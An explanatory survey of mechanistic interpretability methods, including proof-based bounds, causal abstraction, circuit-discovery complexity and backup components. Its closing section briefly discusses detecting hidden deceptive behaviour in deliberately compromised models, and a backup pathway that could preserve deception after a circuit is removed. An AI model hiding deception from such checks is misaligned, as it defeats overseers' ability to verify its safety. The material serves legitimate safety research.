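The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its bound drops 25 more points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. Unlike description length, proof length measures computation. If one explanation gives a tighter bound and another a shorter proof, these measures alone don't determine which is better.

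As the last two rows show, the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. But among proofs of the same kind, networks whose attention matched the explanation more closely tended to have tighter bounds, which supports using the bound to measure faithfulness.

A proof can also fail because small errors add up from step to step, as they can in Palumbo and colleagues' tests. Gross and colleagues had no short argument that the errors in their networks would cancel, so they assumed the worst case, and some of their approximations gave useless bounds. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

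### Rival explanations of the same networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. In an earlier explanation, each neuron responds the same way to all the reorderings within certain sets, called cosets. The paper's own explanation also specifies how the weights of different neurons are related.

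An idealised network was built from each explanation, and the margin by which it prefers the right answer was calculated. A bound was then placed on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than this bound.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, with bounds near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the explanation. Among the 55% of networks with no such mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input.

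Causal interventions had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier study's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, the effects were in the same direction as before. But a bound of 0% is also weak evidence against an explanation. The coset pattern is present in all these networks, and a better proof might use it.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same standard to the modular addition networks. Zhong and colleagues, in their work on the Pizza algorithm, had described one layer by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The newer paper explains the layer as approximating an integral. According to Wu and colleagues, this makes it possible to bound the error in linear time.

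### Proving behaviour without finding the mechanism

A proof covers every case in its region, so it can rule out rare failures that random interventions would probably miss. But it may not identify the mechanism. For the toy networks A, B and C, multiplying the weights of the two layers is enough to prove that all three are 100% accurate, but this doesn't show which of them computes x + y first. The three networks also have the same sufficient features, so those features can't distinguish A from B, although patching did.

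A certificate for a network's internal activations can come closer to describing its mechanism, but it takes a lot of computation for language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified how closely sparse autoencoders reproduce the activations of GPT-2, and also certified transcoders, which imitate part of a layer's computation using sparse features. For each layer, they collected the activations produced by variants of a sentence, then bounded the largest error over the whole region these activations span. The autoencoder's error at layer 1 was provably below 1, which is about the size of the changes the variants cause in the activations. Errors were larger in later layers. A search for large errors found the same trend, so loose bounds are not the only cause of the increase.

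Including the verifier's bounds in the training loss lowered the autoencoder's certified error at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 across the region. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Stability alone would not be enough, because an autoencoder that always activated the same features would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

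These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To certify the whole model, the outputs of each block of layers would have to stay within the region certified for the next block. At layer 6, the certified region is still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff propose computing tighter bounds, enlarging the regions, or retraining parts of the model to make it easier to verify.

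## Building abstractions for large networks

Early tests of causal abstraction used small networks trained for a single task. In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* extended the approach to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount was between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They wrote four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly and looked for the variables of each in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

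| Algorithm | Variable to find | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Check each limit separately | Whether the amount is on the right side of each limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | Midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Store the price range | Both limits together | 72% | about 60% |

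Boundless DAS learns how many dimensions each variable needs by placing movable boundaries between the blocks of coordinates assigned to different variables. The boundaries start out blurred so that gradient descent can shift them, and they sharpen during training. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of a layer's dimensions.

The two algorithms that check limits also passed tests on new prompts. Directions learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked equally well with 2.51 to 5.51. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", IIA fell only from 86% to 83%. A network of the same design with random weights scored up to 69%, about what a constant answer would score, but fell to 0% on all these checks. The results are good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the limits, but they don't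 show how it compares two numbers, because the successful algorithms treat each comparison as a single step.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to much larger models, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The hypothesis is that the model numbers the drinks in order of appearance, works out the number of the right drink, and then uses that number to look up the drink.

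In one test, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink, in the base story and tea, the first drink, in the source story. If a patch transfers only the drink's number (first or second), the model should answer with the base story's first drink, beer, which is wrong for both stories. In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching the last token at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced beer. Patching it after layer 56 produced tea, so the model seems to look up the drink between those layers. The test used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

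### Writing the high-level model in advance

A short algorithm can solve the price task, but nobody can write one for continuing an arbitrary text, where the next word may depend on grammar, facts, arithmetic or a character's motives. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search that starts from a given algorithm can't discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody has specified. If every candidate algorithm has a low IIA, it could therefore be because researchers have not thought of the right one.

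*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI; Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) reduces what researchers have to specify. Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA depends only on the answer the high-level model predicts after a patch, not on the model's steps. PSI therefore replaces the model's algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a patch should change the answer.

Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. The researcher supplies only the labels in order and the rule that the base should take the source's position. If the patch works, the model should answer A. PSI learns which directions to patch as follows:

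1. Record the probability that the model gives each listed answer, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If the base gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other labels 0.05 each, the rescaled values are 0.82 for C and 0.06 for each of the others.
2. Do the same for a randomly chosen source question, and apply the rule to get the target probabilities for the base.
3. Patch the current directions from the source into the base, and compare the new probabilities with the target.
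4. Adjust the directions to reduce the difference, and repeat with other pairs.

| Input | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | Complete algorithm | List of answers and a rule for changing them |
| Expected result of a patch | Computed by the algorithm | Usually derived from the model's own probabilities |
| Pairs of inputs | Chosen in advance | Random |
| Correct answers | Used for training and for filtering inputs | Used only for filtering, which is optional |

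PSI matched or beat the published DAS scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and variable for science and multiple-choice questions and the carry in addition, with each method evaluated at its best layer. However, PSI was trained on more data. When Muratore and Mathis matched the data and training time in one of these cases, the two methods were about equal. PSI did worse than DAS on the city attributes in RAVEL.

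PSI had its clearest advantage on natural science questions, which no short algorithm can answer. In 111 pairs of questions, the model had answered the source question wrongly. After a patch, it gave the same wrong answer to the base question in 86% of these pairs with PSI and 72% with directions trained on the correct answers. PSI therefore tracked the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones.

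A second version of PSI also learns how to set the variable to a requested value without a source question. The model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time when the variable was a multiple-choice position, but only 63.7% of the time when it was the carry, compared with 50% for guessing.

PSI finds where a variable is, but not how the network computes it. For a science question, it can find where the network represents the position of the chosen option, but it can't explain how the network arrived at that option. How much work PSI saves also depends on the variable. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list has to contain 75 and 65, so the researcher still has to solve the problem. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that a suitable list may be hard to write for more abstract variables, and open-ended text has no short list.

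### Choosing the units

Researchers must also decide what a variable may consist of, such as neurons, attention heads or learned directions. The table shows how this choice affects the search for the model's answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The scores, from *MIB*, are IIA averaged across layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| What the patch replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
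|---|---|---|---|
| Entire activation vector | 61% (100%) | 77% (100%) | 35% (99%) |
| Selected neurons | 84% (99%) | 86% (100%) | 46% (94%) |
| Selected principal components | 57% (96%) | 65% (99%) | 22% (76%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73% (90%) | 80% (99%) | – |
| Directions learned by DAS | 95% (97%) | 94% (100%) | 86% (95%) |

DAS finds information about the answer in far more layers of Qwen than principal components do, so a researcher who used only principal components might conclude that most layers carry little of it. The gaps between methods shrink at each method's best layer, so the choice of units matters most for explaining the intermediate steps.

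Some units can't represent certain mechanisms. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 53% of the total effect on the verdict. A circuit made only of attention heads, like the usual circuit for the name-completion task IOI, could not include that neuron.

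Barez and colleagues note that the appropriate level of description depends on a researcher's priorities. One researcher might explain a circuit by how attention moves information, while another might use a simplified description of the same circuit's weights. The best response so far is to learn the units from interventions, which gave DAS the highest averages in the table. Non-linear methods substantially improved the scores in the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues organised on the same benchmark, but such flexible maps can also make false explanations fit.

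Sparse autoencoders pose a further problem. Researchers often study the autoencoder as a substitute for the network, but it may reproduce the network's activations by a different computation, and its features may have no counterpart in the network. Barez and colleagues suggest treating the substitute as a high-level model and testing it with interchange interventions. They also propose using the same interventions to train better substitutes.

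### How hard it is to find a circuit

Once researchers have chosen the units, they still have to search an enormous number of combinations. The 156 main components of GPT-2 Small, for example, form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any algorithm could avoid an exhaustive search. It studies multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a unit. These networks of simple layers also make up a large part of every transformer.

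One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that, running alone, reproduces the network's output on one input. This problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a still harder class, because even checking a proposed circuit may require a long search for an input on which it fails.

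Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest circuit remains hard under a standard measure, even when the network is shallow and has few inputs and the circuit is small. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal or patching changes the output.

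A less strict kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal, is easy to find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Suppose we remove a network's neurons in a fixed order. The network works at the start and fails once they are all gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. We can find such a point by testing the middle of the order and then repeatedly halving the interval. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

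Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain the mixed results of circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, runs too quickly to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits work on the test inputs but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out success on a particular trained network. A network might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also point out that software for logic problems often works well on NP-complete problems in practice, and that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on known inputs into a logic problem. Checking for redundancy is feasible if there are few suspected neurons. Twenty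 neurons have about a million combinations, which a computer can test one by one.

DAS avoids this search through subsets, but its gradient descent can get stuck on a poor alignment. The Alpaca study therefore ran each search three times and reported the best result. Every step also takes more computation on a large model. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of sparse substitute for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU hours. Researchers could reduce the computation by studying a smaller model instead, if they could show that the larger one uses the same algorithm.

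### When other components compensate

Ablating a component may have little effect even if the model normally relies mostly on it, because backup components can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads, called name movers, lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together had 1.9 times as much effect as the sum of their separate effects.

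Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of removing each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. CoAx ranked a known backup above another head with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40, so general damage doesn't explain the result. CoAx still requires researchers to know which main components to remove first.

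Ahmad and colleagues question whether such components are really backups that switch on. In the models that judge true and false statements, they found many components that already oppose the verdict in the intact network. If an ablation weakens the signal for the verdict, this opposition weakens too, which looks like compensation. They call these components counterweights and describe their contribution to the verdict by

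E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is the strength of the signal in the neurons that carry the verdict. It is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is absent, and −1 when those neurons are given the activations they have on the opposite statement. A counterweight has a negative γ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component lowers the model's preference for the right verdict by 0.5 in the intact network, but raises it by 0.5 when the signal is absent.

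The rule also shows why ablations are hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The signal is absent at the midpoint, 2. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it past 1, so it signals "false" even more strongly than it normally does on the false statement. This corresponds to λ = −2 on the true statement and λ = 2 on the false one, so on the false statement the ablation strengthens support for the right verdict instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore patch such neurons to chosen values of λ instead of setting them to zero.

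Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate ones fairly well. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The rule may not hold for the other three heads, and the main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. CoAx compares only two conditions, so its results can't show whether a head switches on suddenly or responds gradually.

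Both accounts imply that an abstraction needs to include compensation to predict what happens after a component fails. For IOI, a high-level model with only the name movers would wrongly predict that removing them stops the network from choosing the right name.

### From narrow prompts to other inputs

Researchers need prompts with predictable answers, so they usually test abstractions on a small part of what a model can do. The Alpaca study used limits 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because the model made too many errors outside that range. Checks with other prices and wordings show that the explanation is not tied to one prompt, but they all used the same task.

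An explanation can fail after a much smaller change. Muratore and Mathis learned the directions that carry the correct option's position in questions labelled with capital letters. These directions worked perfectly with lowercase letters, and they transferred a position from a question with numbered options to one with lettered options at least 92% of the time. But when the base question had numbered options, the model followed the source less than 50% of the time, although it answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model must therefore use some other information as well when the options are numbered, which tests with letters alone would not have shown.

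The best response is to vary the prompts in ways that should not change the mechanism, and to state the range that the tests covered. This requires many tests if the explanation fails only rarely. Prakash and colleagues also tested their account on stories from BigToM, an independent dataset, and report that it generalises to them. This is stronger evidence than more stories from their own template would have been, but it is still limited to questions about what characters believe.

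### Are partial abstractions enough?

In their November 2026 survey of research on neural network internals, Barez and colleagues describe two positions on how much of a network researchers need to explain. On one view, a complete explanation is impractical, and waiting for one could delay useful applications. Partial understanding may be enough if developers combine it with tests and safeguards that address the model's behaviour directly. For example, researchers have detected hidden deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests missed by examining the activations of deliberately compromised models, which doesn't require explaining everything else the models do.

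Barez and colleagues take the opposing view that the unexplained parts may contain the behaviour that matters most. They warn that someone could remove a circuit for deception and declare the model safe, even though a backup pathway has taken over. They also describe any mapping from a network to a readable causal model as lossy. Measuring what the mapping leaves out is hard because it requires understanding the original computation.

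Barez and colleagues mostly favor partial understanding. They think developers should generally be allowed to release systems that are not fully transparent if those systems meet well-defined practical standards, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. They also expect interpretability to remain one safeguard among several.

The choice between these positions depends on what claim an explanation has to support. The Alpaca abstraction is enough to support the claim that the model checks price limits. No collection of such abstractions can show that a model has no harmful mechanism, because that claim also covers the parts and inputs the collection leaves out. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report what they searched, for instance by stating that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.
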